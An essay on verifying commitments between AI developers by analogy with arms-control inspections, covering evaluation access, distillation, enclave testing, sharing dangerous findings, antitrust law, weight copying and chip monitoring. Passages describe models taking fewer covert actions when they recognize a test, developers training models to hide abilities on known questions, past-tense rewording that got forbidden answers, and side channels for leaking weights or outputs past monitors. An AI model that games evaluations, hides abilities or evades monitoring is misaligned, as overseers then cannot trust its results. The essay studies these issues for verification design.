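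Still, members could find and discuss such problems before they affected a real mission. At a trial in Germany in 1997, 40 observers from 20 countries spent a week examining one plane, its target and its film laboratory, and passed all 24 combinations of equipment. AI developers could likewise examine automatic graders together before relying on them, including graders like the one that misjudged Claude's answers in 2025.

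### Yes-or-no answers about warheads

Inspectors can safely be shown a blurry photograph of a tank, but almost any measurement of a nuclear warhead could reveal something about its design. Confirming that a country is dismantling warheads therefore requires a different kind of limit, such as an information barrier. The UK government's *UK arms control verification programme* describes this as a system that takes data from a measuring device, compares it with preset criteria, and displays only a pass or a fail.

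Britain and Norway began building an information barrier together in 2007. Norway has no nuclear weapons, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids Britain to help it acquire any, so the two teams had to design the device without secret information about warheads.

Plutonium gives off gamma rays in a pattern that depends on its mix of isotopes. The device measures this pattern to work out the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240, which is high in plutonium made for weapons. It shows only whether the ratio is above an agreed threshold, so the host can keep the exact ratio secret.

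In 2012 the teams tried the device on real plutonium at Dounreay, a nuclear site in Scotland. They adjusted it to make its calculations more accurate and tested it again in 2014 on internationally recognized standard samples. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), by the two governments, reports that the device can confirm weapons-grade plutonium in a laboratory. The governments describe it as a research tool and warn that using it in a real inspection would be challenging.

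Passing the test doesn't prove that an object is a warhead, because a lump of weapons-grade plutonium that had never been in a weapon would pass too. The inspectors also need evidence of where the object came from, such as an unbroken record of its movements since it left a missile.

Both sides also have to trust the box. The host might worry that it secretly stores the measurements, and the inspector might worry that the host has rigged it to show a pass. The teams tried to reduce both fears by designing the box together from ordinary commercial parts. They also wrote the software in both a high-level language and low-level code close to what the machine runs, to learn which was easier to check.

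The same project showed that a host can protect its secrets so well that an inspection becomes useless. In 2010 the two countries rehearsed managed access, in which the host hides sensitive details while still trying to answer the inspectors' question. British staff at the Atomic Weapons Establishment played the host and Norwegians played the inspectors. The hosts had instructions to put security first and help only when asked. They withheld the building's plans and wouldn't discuss how the warhead containers were made. The Norwegians therefore couldn't judge whether their seals would work or whether the hosts could fool their radiation detector, and they left with an incomplete understanding of the site. Norway and the United Kingdom concluded that the parties should agree on detailed procedures well before a visit, because a nervous host who improvises tends to hide too much.

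### What each level of access reveals

An AI company can also choose how much to show. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) lists the options and the risks of each.

At a minimum, a company can let inspectors question its model the way customers do, which discloses almost no new information. Inspectors can find obvious weaknesses this way, but filters may hide a dangerous ability, and any set of questions covers only a tiny share of what people might ask. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that most outside evaluators had no better access than this at the end of 2025.

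A company can also switch off the filters, or supply a version of the model that it never trained to refuse harmful requests. The tester can then better judge how much the model could help a criminal who got around its protections. But a dishonest tester could use this version for a cyberattack, and even an honest one may learn where the filters are weak.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and companies often hide some or all of it from customers. If a model fails a chemistry question, its reasoning may show whether it lacked the knowledge or withheld it. But the reasoning is also a set of worked solutions, which makes it more valuable than the answers to anyone training a competing model.

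With deeper access, the tester can see the probability a model assigns to each possible next word. These probabilities let the tester estimate how often the model would do something rare without asking the same question thousands of times, but they can also help a rival work out the model's size and structure. With full white-box access, the tester can watch the model's internal activity and retrain it to see what it is capable of. Charnock and colleagues cite research in which such methods uncovered dangerous abilities that questioning had missed. The greatest danger at this level is theft of the weights, but the company doesn't have to hand them over. Testers can work on its premises or through an interface that keeps the weights on its servers.

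Training records show what kinds of data went into a model, which helps a tester guess what the model may have learned. They also show how the company chose and filtered that data, one of the things a competitor would most like to know.

How much of this access an inspector needs depends on the commitment being checked. An inspector checking a compute limit may need only the chip records, not access to the model. An inspector checking a promise not to release a model with certain hacking skills needs a version without safeguards, but does not need the training recipe. Rivals could agree on the narrowest access needed to check each commitment, much as the British and Norwegian device checked one ratio and nothing else about the plutonium.

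Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of the risks with methods from other industries, such as temporary accounts, activity logs, supervised reading rooms and confidentiality agreements. These would probably work better when the inspectors come from a nonprofit than from a rival, because a rival could still benefit from what its inspectors remember, even if a log shows which files they opened.

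### Distillation

Companies have a more specific reason to fear test access. A rival can distill a model without its weights by training its own model on the answers, and it can reuse each answer as often as it likes.

A few thousand answers from one model can be enough to help improve another. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, describes a project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University that selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1. The researchers translated them with another OpenAI model, assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages, and used these to improve a model from Alibaba. A thorough safety evaluation could easily produce 5,000 answers.

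In September 2026 three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused six Chinese companies of distilling American AI models on an industrial scale (*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, 2026). The agencies said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) over millions of exchanges with Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The companies allegedly hid behind resellers known as "transfer stations," and some allegedly collected the models' reasoning as well as their answers.

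The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' strategy, but two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor among several, including advances in engineering and model design. Distillation also can't reproduce everything a leading model can do. It isn't illegal in itself, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of use. Chinese officials defend it as a standard technique. According to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026), China's commerce ministry said in July that many American companies had distilled Chinese models too.

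If the accusations are right, they weaken the case against letting inspectors test released models, because anyone who can get millions of answers through a reseller gains little from a few thousand more during an official test of the same model. Inspection adds risk mainly when it exposes what customers can't get, such as unreleased models and complete reasoning. A regime could allow extensive testing of released models and set tighter limits on access to everything else.

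The agencies advise companies to "subtly alter responses" when they suspect distillation, to make the stolen answers less useful. An inspector who sends thousands of similar questions may look like a distiller and get altered answers by accident. A company could also use the same software to mislead an inspector on purpose. Exempting the inspector's account would solve the first problem, but the company would then know which account was the inspector's and could tailor its answers to make a good impression.

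### Testing a model without seeing it

Computer scientists have been working on an equivalent of the information barrier that runs an agreed test on a private model and releases only the result. It relies on a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that encrypts its contents so that even the machine's operator cannot read them. The enclave can also issue a certificate showing which software it ran.

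The test has to be private too. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) points out that a developer who knew the questions could train its model to hide an ability on those tasks, or to behave safely only on them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) criticizes most proposals for protecting the company's secrets but neglecting the tester's. Some of these proposals require the company to read and approve all of the tester's code.

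*Double Blind Evals* (2026) sets out a procedure for testing a model without revealing the company's weights to the tester or the tester's questions to the company. The tester writes the questions and code using a mock version of the model's interface. The company and the tester then send the weights and questions over encrypted connections to a secure enclave, where the two are first combined.

Britain's AI Safety Institute, Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined have tried evaluating an AI model inside a secure enclave. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) reports that Anthropic supplied the model and the institute supplied test code and a set of biology questions. The enclave certified that it ran only code that both had approved, and the evaluation took less than two hours.

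The trial demonstrated the procedure on an easy case. It used GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model that is tiny by current standards. Both the model and the questions were already public, so a failure of the protection would have harmed nobody. In another prototype, according to *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, the testers could see the model's architecture but not its weights.

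Commercial services suggest that larger models are feasible. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft service that runs language models inside protected virtual machines. A public policy specifies which versions of the model and its instructions are approved. A customer can check that policy, but a rival would still have to confirm that the approved model is the one the company uses, just as nuclear inspectors need to know where a piece of plutonium came from.

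Even short results can reveal confidential information. If an inspector may ask whether a model's score is above a threshold, and may choose a new threshold each time, ten answers are enough to narrow the score to about a thousandth of its possible range. The parties should therefore fix the threshold and the number of runs in advance. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) suggests adding random noise to results, or using zero-knowledge proofs, which show mathematically that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. Noise can make a model close to the threshold appear to be on the wrong side of it.

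The hardware is harder to agree on. If the enclave has a hidden flaw, the tester might steal the weights, or the company might read the questions or forge the result. The company hosting the machine can physically tamper with it, and the manufacturer may know of weaknesses that nobody else does. Two American companies might both trust an American chip, but a Chinese company would have good reason to hesitate, as would an American company asked to trust a Chinese chip.

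The Open Skies rule on commercial equipment offers a partial answer. The two sides could buy a batch of identical machines on the open market, choose one at random for the test, and let each side take apart some of the others. That would make it hard to plant a flaw in one machine, though it wouldn't help if every machine of that type had the same flaw. They would also have to guard the chosen machine from then on. Norway and the United Kingdom found that checking equipment to both sides' satisfaction and then keeping it secure was elaborate and slow, even for a simple detector.

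### Why a test is harder to certify than a camera

If both sides trust the hardware completely, they can be sure which test ran on which model, but they may still disagree about what the result means.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) argues that arms control has depended on physical measurements that experts can check independently. For example, a certified camera's photograph of an airfield in clear weather can show that no tanks are standing in the open, and inspectors under the INF Treaty could tell an SS-20 from an SS-25 by measuring neutrons. There is no comparable way to detect a harmful ability or tendency in an AI system before it causes damage.

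A test can prove that a model has an ability, but failing to find the ability proves much less, since a better tester might have succeeded. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in every 1,000 attempts, a tester who tries 100 times has about a 10% chance of seeing it, while one who tries 3,000 times has about a 95% chance. The result also depends on the tester's skill. In the 2025 exchange, putting a forbidden request in the past tense often got an answer that other wordings did not.

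Outside evaluators often have little time. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers calls for at least 20 business days for most evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had only a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They write that evaluators with less than about three weeks usually can't design new methods or repeat tests that went wrong.

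Rivals have one advantage as inspectors. Because they want to find problems, they would probably keep testing after a reassuring result, when a company's own staff may stop. But a competitor may hesitate to use its best techniques in front of the host's monitor, since the host could learn them. An enclave that hides the tester's methods would help.

A model may also behave differently because it recognizes the test. A tank looks the same to an aerial camera whether or not its crew knows about the flight, unless they cover it, but a model reads every word of the test and can recognize it from an artificial scenario. When OpenAI and Apollo Research tested models for deception in 2025, the models' written reasoning often mentioned that they might be under evaluation. The models took fewer covert actions when their reasoning treated the situation as a test, and more when it didn't. Charnock and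 colleagues note that Apollo had a similar concern about the low rates of deception it found in Claude Sonnet 4.5. A good score may therefore be weak evidence of how a model behaves in actual use.

Access to the reasoning helps because a tester can look for signs that the model recognized the test and discount those results, but a model can recognize a test without writing that down. Testers can also make their scenarios more realistic, for instance by basing them on records of ordinary use, but the host's customers may not want a rival to read their conversations.

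Borrowing from the painted bars, developers could still jointly train a few reference models, hide a known ability in each, and require every testing team to find it before inspecting a real model. This would screen out careless teams and weak methods. It wouldn't show that a team could find a different ability in a different model, and developers would need new reference models as methods improved.

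AI inspectors should handle disagreement between teams differently from Open Skies inspectors, who discarded the highest and lowest readings because an extreme reading was probably a mistake. If nine teams fail to get a model to break into a test network and the tenth succeeds, the tenth result is the important one, as long as the other teams can reproduce it.

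## Sharing the results

Other teams need a record that both sides accept before they can believe a result, let alone reproduce it. A photograph of tanks near a border is little use if the country that owns the tanks can dismiss it as a fake. Article IX of the *Treaty on Open Skies* therefore sets rules for handling every roll of film from the end of the flight until each side has its own copy.

### From the camera to the archive

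In the example of the Swedish flight over Russia, with Sweden supplying the aircraft, the film stays on board until the flight ends, and the crew can't transmit anything from the air. When the crew takes a roll out of the camera, they seal it in a container in front of both countries' representatives.

If Sweden develops the film, it has ten days after the aircraft leaves Russia. If a Russian laboratory develops it, the laboratory has three days after the aircraft reaches the point of exit. Either way, the other country can send two officials to watch the staff break the seal, develop the film and copy it. The laboratory also develops a test strip with 21 steps from light to dark, which both sides examine. If the staff had spoiled the film, by accident or on purpose, the steps would probably come out wrong.

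Sweden then keeps the original negative, and Russia can have a copy made directly from it. Because both countries have the pictures, Sweden can't easily doctor them and Russia can't easily deny what they show. If a flight ends early, the observing country may keep the pictures only if the flight counts against both countries' quotas.

Some aircraft carry two identical cameras and produce two originals. The country that did not supply the aircraft then picks the one it wants. On the Swedish flight, Russia would choose.

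This works like letting one child cut the cake and the other choose a slice. Suppose Sweden secretly fitted one camera with a better lens, hoping to keep the sharper film for itself. Russia wouldn't know which film was better, but it would have an even chance of taking it. Sweden would have about a one in 1,000 chance of keeping the better film ten times in a row, so it has little reason to make the films different. Choosing doesn't help if Sweden has rigged both cameras the same way. Russia has to rely on certification and the inspection before the flight to catch that.

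### Copies for every member

Every member of the treaty can request copies of the pictures from any flight, including flights it took no part in. Members know what to ask for because they all receive notice of each flight and a report afterward. A member that requests copies must also tell the observed party, which therefore learns who is studying its territory.

This right was potentially worth more to a small country than its own quota. Portugal could make at most two flights a year, but it could have requested pictures from all 67 flights that members made in the treaty's first year. It didn't need an aircraft or a satellite, and it didn't have to rely on a larger ally's account of what a secret satellite photograph showed. But it had no say over where other countries flew, and it needed analysts who could interpret the pictures.

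Members may use the pictures "exclusively for the attainment of the purposes of this Treaty." This rule is hard to enforce, because nobody can see what an analyst does with a photograph back home. The limit on the pictures' sharpness probably protects the observed country better. Who may see the pictures became a serious dispute after the United States left and Russia demanded that the remaining members not share them with Washington.

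New START was much more secretive. The United States and Russia exchanged detailed data about their nuclear forces, but Article VII of the treaty restricted what they could publish. Each government could release information about its own weapons and the overall totals for both sides. Missile identification numbers, site diagrams and geographic coordinates stayed confidential unless both agreed to release them, so other countries, such as Poland, could read the totals but could not check them.

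The New START treaty let inspectors count the warheads on a missile, partly because only one other government would learn the details. The Open Skies treaty shared its pictures with more than 30 countries, but kept them too blurry to reveal how a weapon worked. AI developers will probably need both approaches, because only some of their findings are safe to share widely.

### Keeping a record of an AI test

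In an AI test, the equivalent of the film is the full transcript of prompts and answers, along with the settings and model version. A score alone is a poor substitute, because Anthropic could not have spotted the bias in OpenAI's grader without reading the answers.

Companies can guard a transcript against tampering with a hash, a short string of characters that a program computes from a file. Changing even one letter of the file produces a different hash. If both companies sign the hash as soon as the test ends, neither can alter the transcript later without the other noticing. They can also give the hash to other developers, who can't read the transcript from it but can use it to check that a copy they receive later is unaltered.

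Very short files need extra protection. If a file contained only a score from 0 to 100, a rival could hash all 101 possible scores and see which one matched. Adding a long random number to the file before hashing it prevents this.

Russia can study Sweden's photographs without making the next flight less useful, but a developer that receives a test transcript can train its model to answer the questions in it. The inspector could instead share only a random selection of questions and answers, and never use those questions again. If the developer disputed its score, a referee could examine the rest.

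### Findings that are dangerous to share

The evidence for some AI findings also serves as instructions, unlike a photograph of an airfield, which doesn't teach anyone to build a bomber.

In July 2026, Anthropic's researchers published two cryptographic attacks that they had found using Claude (*Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, 2026). One targets HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The other is a new attack on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used block cipher. Publishing them was safe because neither affected any system in use.

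The cryptographer Matthew Green's post *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (Cryptography Engineering, 2026) explains why Anthropic's attack on HAWK was much easier to check than its attack on AES. The HAWK attack runs in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so Anthropic could send anyone the code and let them watch it recover keys and forge signatures. The AES attack is a subtler speedup. A computer-checked proof can help confirm such a result, but experts may still have to judge whether it proves the right theorem.

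By December the companies had found something more serious. On December 2, three US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptographic systems in current use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat," according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), but the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which uses different mathematics. The NSA did not specify which systems were affected, according to *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026). Eight companies, including Google, Apple and Microsoft, backed the faster move.

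OpenAI and Anthropic explained their part three days later in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026). Their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies had promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government and restricted access to the findings. They would not publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries. The remedy they published was to move to the post-quantum standards, and they planned to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027.

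This was a sensible compromise, since people could start protecting themselves without learning how to carry out the attack. But it left outsiders unable to judge how serious the problem was. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that a week of conflicting warnings rattled markets.

Secrecy may not last long either. Two companies found weaknesses separately, and they acknowledged that laboratories outside America are also doing research. If five other laboratories each had an independent 2% chance per month of finding a particular flaw, the chance that at least one would find it within a year would be 1 − 0.98⁶⁰, or about 70%.

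A company can sometimes prove that it has an attack without revealing how the attack works. For a signature scheme like HAWK, a skeptic could create a new key pair and send the company only the public key and a message to sign. If the company returned a valid signature, that would show it could forge one. The skeptic would learn which scheme was broken but not how. This wouldn't work for an attack that is faster than earlier ones but still too slow to run.

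### What competition law allows

American companies that share findings with each other also have to consider antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements between companies "in restraint of trade." In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, Felstead (2026) explains that courts treat a few kinds of agreement, such as price fixing, as illegal whatever the circumstances. Courts judge most others by the "rule of reason," which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm.

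Testing each other's models, reporting accidents and comparing safety methods don't stop anyone from competing, so courts would probably judge them by the more lenient rule. An agreement to pause development is riskier, because a court could view it as competitors restricting output. In a later article for Lawfare, Felstead quotes a leading developer that expected to slow down or pause if others near the frontier did so "in a verifiable manner." Inspection would make such an offer more credible, but accepting it could be illegal.

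An inspection could also weaken competition if it revealed too much about a rival's business. Two companies that know each other's release dates and prices can compete less hard without agreeing to. Inspectors should therefore report whether a company kept its promise and leave out its commercial plans.

Companies that are unsure of the law may be afraid to make even legal exchanges. Felstead suggests that this may be why the 2025 tests covered only released models. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had added to the uncertainty in December 2024 by withdrawing their guidelines on collaboration between competitors.

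In September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that they had illegally agreed to slow AI development. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the consumers built their complaint from the companies' public statements. These included Amodei's statement that companies would need an antitrust waiver to coordinate on pace, and Altman's that OpenAI would not wait for one. Such a suit gives executives a reason to say less in public, which would make it harder for rivals to verify each other's intentions.

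Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks had already proposed a narrower solution. Their bill, introduced in July, would let developers share information about certain security risks, such as the theft, distillation or weaponization of American models by adversaries. According to the Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026), companies would have to notify the Justice Department before any coordinated action and would bear the burden of proof. Price fixing and boycotts would stay illegal. A related proposal, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, would protect sharing only if companies do it "exclusively" for an AI security purpose, much like the Open Skies rule on pictures. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) supports the bill as a way to keep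 antitrust law from discouraging legitimate cooperation.

The bill might not cover everything a rival finds. A model's tendency to flatter users, for example, has little to do with foreign adversaries.

Critics see the campaign for an exemption as self-serving. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call it "a ruse." According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, the Trump administration called it "moat-digging," meaning that it would protect the leading companies from competition. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chair, had opposed withdrawing the guidelines in 2024. But Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reported that in September he questioned the sincerity of companies that asked for regulation and an exemption at the same time.

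Others think an exemption is unnecessary. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, surveyed antitrust experts in *AI & Antitrust* (2026) and found that most opposed a formal exemption but saw value in guidance from the agencies. One expert warned that industries have long used safety to justify standards that limit competition.

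Another respondent raised a harder legal problem. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected the argument that a ban on competitive bidding was reasonable because it protected the public from unsafe work. AI companies might likewise be unable to defend a slowdown by arguing that it prevents a catastrophe, even if they are right.

The two sides are partly talking about different things. Miller and the Chamber's experts are probably right that developers can test each other's models and share the results without an exemption. Amodei has a stronger case about limits on the pace of development. A government could avoid much of the problem by imposing the limits itself, since companies would then be obeying a law rather than making an agreement with one another.

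Developers that plan only to share results could write down who will receive what and ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department says whether it currently intends to challenge a proposed arrangement. The letter wouldn't stop consumers from suing, but it would give the companies more certainty than they have now.

### A rule for who learns what

The written rule could divide each finding into a conclusion and a method. The conclusion might be that a model crossed an agreed limit. The method is whatever someone would need to reproduce the result. All participants would learn the conclusion, but a dangerous method would go only to those who need it to reduce the danger.

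| Who receives it | A test score | A dangerous capability | A security flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tested developer | The score and a selection of the questions and answers | The full record, immediately | The full record, immediately |
| All participants | The score, how the inspectors tested, and the developer's reply | Whether the model crossed the limit, and the signed hash | A warning and a remedy |
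| Governments | The same as participants | The method, within a day, if they can help contain the danger | The method, if they can help fix the flaw |
| The public | The same as participants, a week later | The conclusion and the safeguards, before release | The remedy as soon as it is ready; the method once most users are safe |

Someone has to decide whether each finding is published or withheld. A developer might hide an embarrassing score by calling it dangerous, and a rival might claim that a dangerous method is harmless so that it can publish it. The rule could let either company withhold a method for 30 days and require an outside panel to approve any longer delay. As with METR's report on Anthropic, nobody should be able to hide that they are withholding something.

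Applying the rule to test scores would have changed little about the 2025 exchange, except that Anthropic would have received some of the answers behind its score. The rule could also forbid companies from using a rival's scores in advertising. This ban would be easier to enforce than the Open Skies rule on pictures, because advertisements are public.

Dangerous capabilities are a harder case. Suppose developer B gets A's unreleased model to break into a simulated power company. C and D learn that the model crossed the limit, but not how B did it. If both A and B sign the result, C and D still have good reason to believe it, because A would rather not admit that its model crossed the limit. If A refuses to sign, C could repeat the test on A's premises. C and D might be tempted to speed up when they learn the result, but without it they couldn't hold A to whatever the agreement requires.

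Companies sometimes disclose such conclusions voluntarily. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cybersecurity ability and that only trusted testers would initially have access to the most powerful of those abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). The rule would require such disclosure and let a rival check that it was complete.

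The cryptography findings show a gap in the rule. A flaw in widely used encryption endangers banks, browser makers and hospitals outside the agreement. The people who maintain the affected systems may need the method to fix them, but they are neither participants nor a government. The rule should add them as a separate group and give them only what they need for the repair. A fixed deadline for publishing the method would also be a mistake, because replacing encryption across the internet can take years.

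It is also unclear which governments should receive the method. American companies reported their findings to Washington. But the NSA spies on foreign communications as well as protecting American ones, so a Chinese developer would hesitate to join an agreement that gave the agency every new flaw. Washington would object just as strongly to giving the flaws to Beijing. The two governments could still exchange remedies, perhaps through their new incident channel, but they would have to word them carefully, because a capable rival told to stop using an algorithm would know where to look for the flaw.

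## Why copying defeats inspections built to count objects

Arms inspectors usually check a sample of a declared stock, as the Americans did when they counted missiles at Soviet bases. This works because missiles are large, slow to move and hard to duplicate. If inspectors find 30 missiles at one base, those 30 can't also be at another, and their number can't double overnight. Each SS-20 the Soviet Union destroyed also reduced its stock by one.

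An AI model is a file that can be copied, so the number of copies at one site puts no limit on the number elsewhere. A company that deletes a copy in front of an inspector has given up nothing if it kept another.

### How long a copy takes

Consider a model with one trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. If each takes up one byte, the file is one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. A network link that carries 10 gigabits (10 billion bits) per second can copy it in

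8 × 10¹² / 10¹⁰ = 800 seconds

or about 13 minutes. The 72 hours' notice under Open Skies would be enough for 324 copies, one after another, and the hour that New START gave a host to stop moving missiles would be enough for four. Real data centers are often faster. A typical link at the edge of one carries 100 gigabits per second, according to Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, which would cut the time to 80 seconds.

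Shorter notice wouldn't solve the problem. Inspectors could demand that a company freeze its network when they announced a visit, but the company could have saved a spare copy to a separate drive months before. The odds worked out earlier for site visits wouldn't apply either, because the company could keep a forbidden model at an undeclared site during the visit and return it to a declared data center that evening.

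### What a hash of the weights can prove

The hashes that protect test transcripts can also confirm that two companies are talking about the same model. Suppose company A declares the hash of its model's weights, and company B's inspector has a trusted machine compute the hash of the file under test. If the hashes match, B has tested exactly the file A declared, and A hasn't had to hand over the weights.

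B could also ask for the hash of the model that A's customers are using. This would expose a company that submitted a weaker model for the test, which MIRI's *Summary* of its verification research warns about. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit that believes advanced AI will probably kill everyone if companies build it under current conditions.

A matching hash doesn't rule out other versions of the model. A developer could have a second model with no safeguards, and the hash of the first would still match.

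Further training also breaks the match, because it changes the weights. If A trains its model for one more afternoon, the new file will have a completely different hash, and nobody can tell from the two hashes whether the models are nearly identical or dangerously different. Rounding the weights to make the model cheaper to run has the same effect. An honest company that updates its model every few weeks would break the match each time. A cheater could also change a single number in a banned model so that its hash no longer appears on any list.

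A list of permitted hashes would therefore work better than a list of banned ones. Cankaya's MIRI working paper, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, gives an example. Developers would register a hash of every version they save during training, and of the data used between versions. They would then be allowed to run only approved models, even internally. An inspector could repeat a short stretch of training to confirm that one registered version led to the next. That would let an honest company update its model without losing the link to the version inspectors tested.

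Cankaya also describes a way to check that a machine no longer holds a copy. The inspector fills its memory and drives with random data, then asks for pieces of the data at unpredictable moments. If the machine returns them correctly and quickly enough, it has no room left for a model. This takes tens of minutes for the working memory of a group of servers, and hours for the drives. It is probably the closest thing in AI to watching workers cut up a missile, but it can't show whether any other machine holds a copy.

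### Counting chips

A stored copy of an AI model can't do anything until someone runs it on chips. Nobody can send a chip over a network, and in 2023 a leading one cost about $30,000. The main response to the copying problem is therefore to inspect the chips.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, explain why chips are a better target than the other things AI development needs. Electricity has too many other uses, and data and algorithms take up too little space to find. They divide the inspectors' job into four checks:

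- the company did the work it declared;
- that work followed the rules;
- the declared data centers did no other large-scale work;
- nobody has a large hidden stock of chips.

A cheater has to get past only one of these checks, so the whole system is about as strong as the weakest one.

The count would start with a declaration. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, models this on the itemized list of nuclear material that the International Atomic Energy Agency requires from each facility. The AI version would list a data center's chips, servers, memory and networking equipment. Krawec rates its feasibility as low for now, because no international body has the power to demand it. But rival developers wouldn't need such a body, because they could exchange lists directly, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with their missiles. The lists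 would have to include chips the developers rented from cloud companies.

Inspectors would then compare the lists with the chipmakers' sales records. Suppose the records show that A received 500,000 chips. A declares 480,000 and produces the remains of 5,000 broken ones. It still has to account for the other 15,000.

Tracking new chips is realistic because so few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU* that TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three companies make the fast memory AI chips need, and only ASML makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. Inspectors at a handful of factories could follow each new chip from production to a monitored data center.

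Chips already in use are much harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate by Epoch AI, a research group, that there were 20.2 million frontier AI chips in the world. Epoch had located the facilities housing 15% of them. It could trace 15.7 million to the company that owned them, but another 3.4 million belonged to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Epoch looked only for large sites and relied on public sources, so a government with subpoenas and spies could do better.

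Satellites can reliably spot a data center that uses more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but they may miss smaller ones. That could matter a great deal if an agreement set a low limit on training. MIRI's draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations. If each H100 manages 10¹⁵ useful operations per second, a data center with 10,000 of them would reach that limit in about 28 hours, and satellites might miss a building of that size.

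Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as the compute needed for a violation falls, the search for hidden chips is the first part of verification to fail. They also reviewed eight proposals for AI agreements and found that most of the attention went to monitoring known chips.

### Checking what the chips are doing

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to find out what the chips are computing without learning the company's secrets.

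One of the simplest options is to restrict the cables connecting groups of chips. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange large updates, while chips that answer customers' questions mostly send and receive text. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) give the example of a group of 128 chips with fast connections to one another and a very slow connection to everything else. The group could serve customers but couldn't efficiently join a large training run. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing technology. Inspectors would need physical access but wouldn't have to see any code.

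Rerunning a sample of the company's work would reveal more. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues designed a device for this purpose, to be placed on each cable between a data center and the outside world. It hashes the data passing through and sends the inspector only the hashes, while the company keeps the data. Later, the inspector picks some hashes at random. The company must then supply the matching data to a secure facility, where other machines repeat the declared calculation and report whether they get the same result.

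The inspector never sees the data but already has the hashes, so the company can't rewrite its records afterward. The two sides don't have to trust each other's chips, because a simple glass splitter in the optical fiber gives both the same signal. The company can therefore confirm that the device sends out only hashes.

Sampling works well here because the number of checks needed doesn't grow with the size of the data center. If one record in 1,000 is false, 3,000 random checks will very probably find a false one, whether there are a million records or a trillion.

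Monitoring the cables also makes it harder to get a copy out. A company that secretly trained a model in a monitored data center and sent it out over the cables would have to explain a terabyte of outgoing data. It might instead try to smuggle the file out through radio signals, sound or the power lines. Cankaya thinks that inspectors can't block these channels but could realistically hold them below a few kilobits per second. At one kilobit per second, a terabyte would take about 250 years to leak. Someone could still carry the file out on a drive in a few minutes, so guards would also have to control who and what left the building.

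The same slow leak could still carry about 20 words per second, so a company might run a forbidden model inside the data center and smuggle out its answers.

Repeating a calculation exactly is also hard. AI chips round intermediate results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different answer. If inspectors tolerated such differences, a cheater could hide information in them. Cankaya argues that companies can avoid the problem by recording a few details, such as how many requests a chip handled at once, and has demonstrated the approach on Qwen3 4B, a small model.

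### How ready the methods are

Baker and colleagues sort the main methods into six layers. In principle, inspectors could make all four checks with any one layer, and the others would provide backup.

| Layer | How it would work | How ready it is | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips sign records of their own work | Limited versions exist | Skilled attackers can probably defeat current chips, and replacing 4 million could cost $120 billion |
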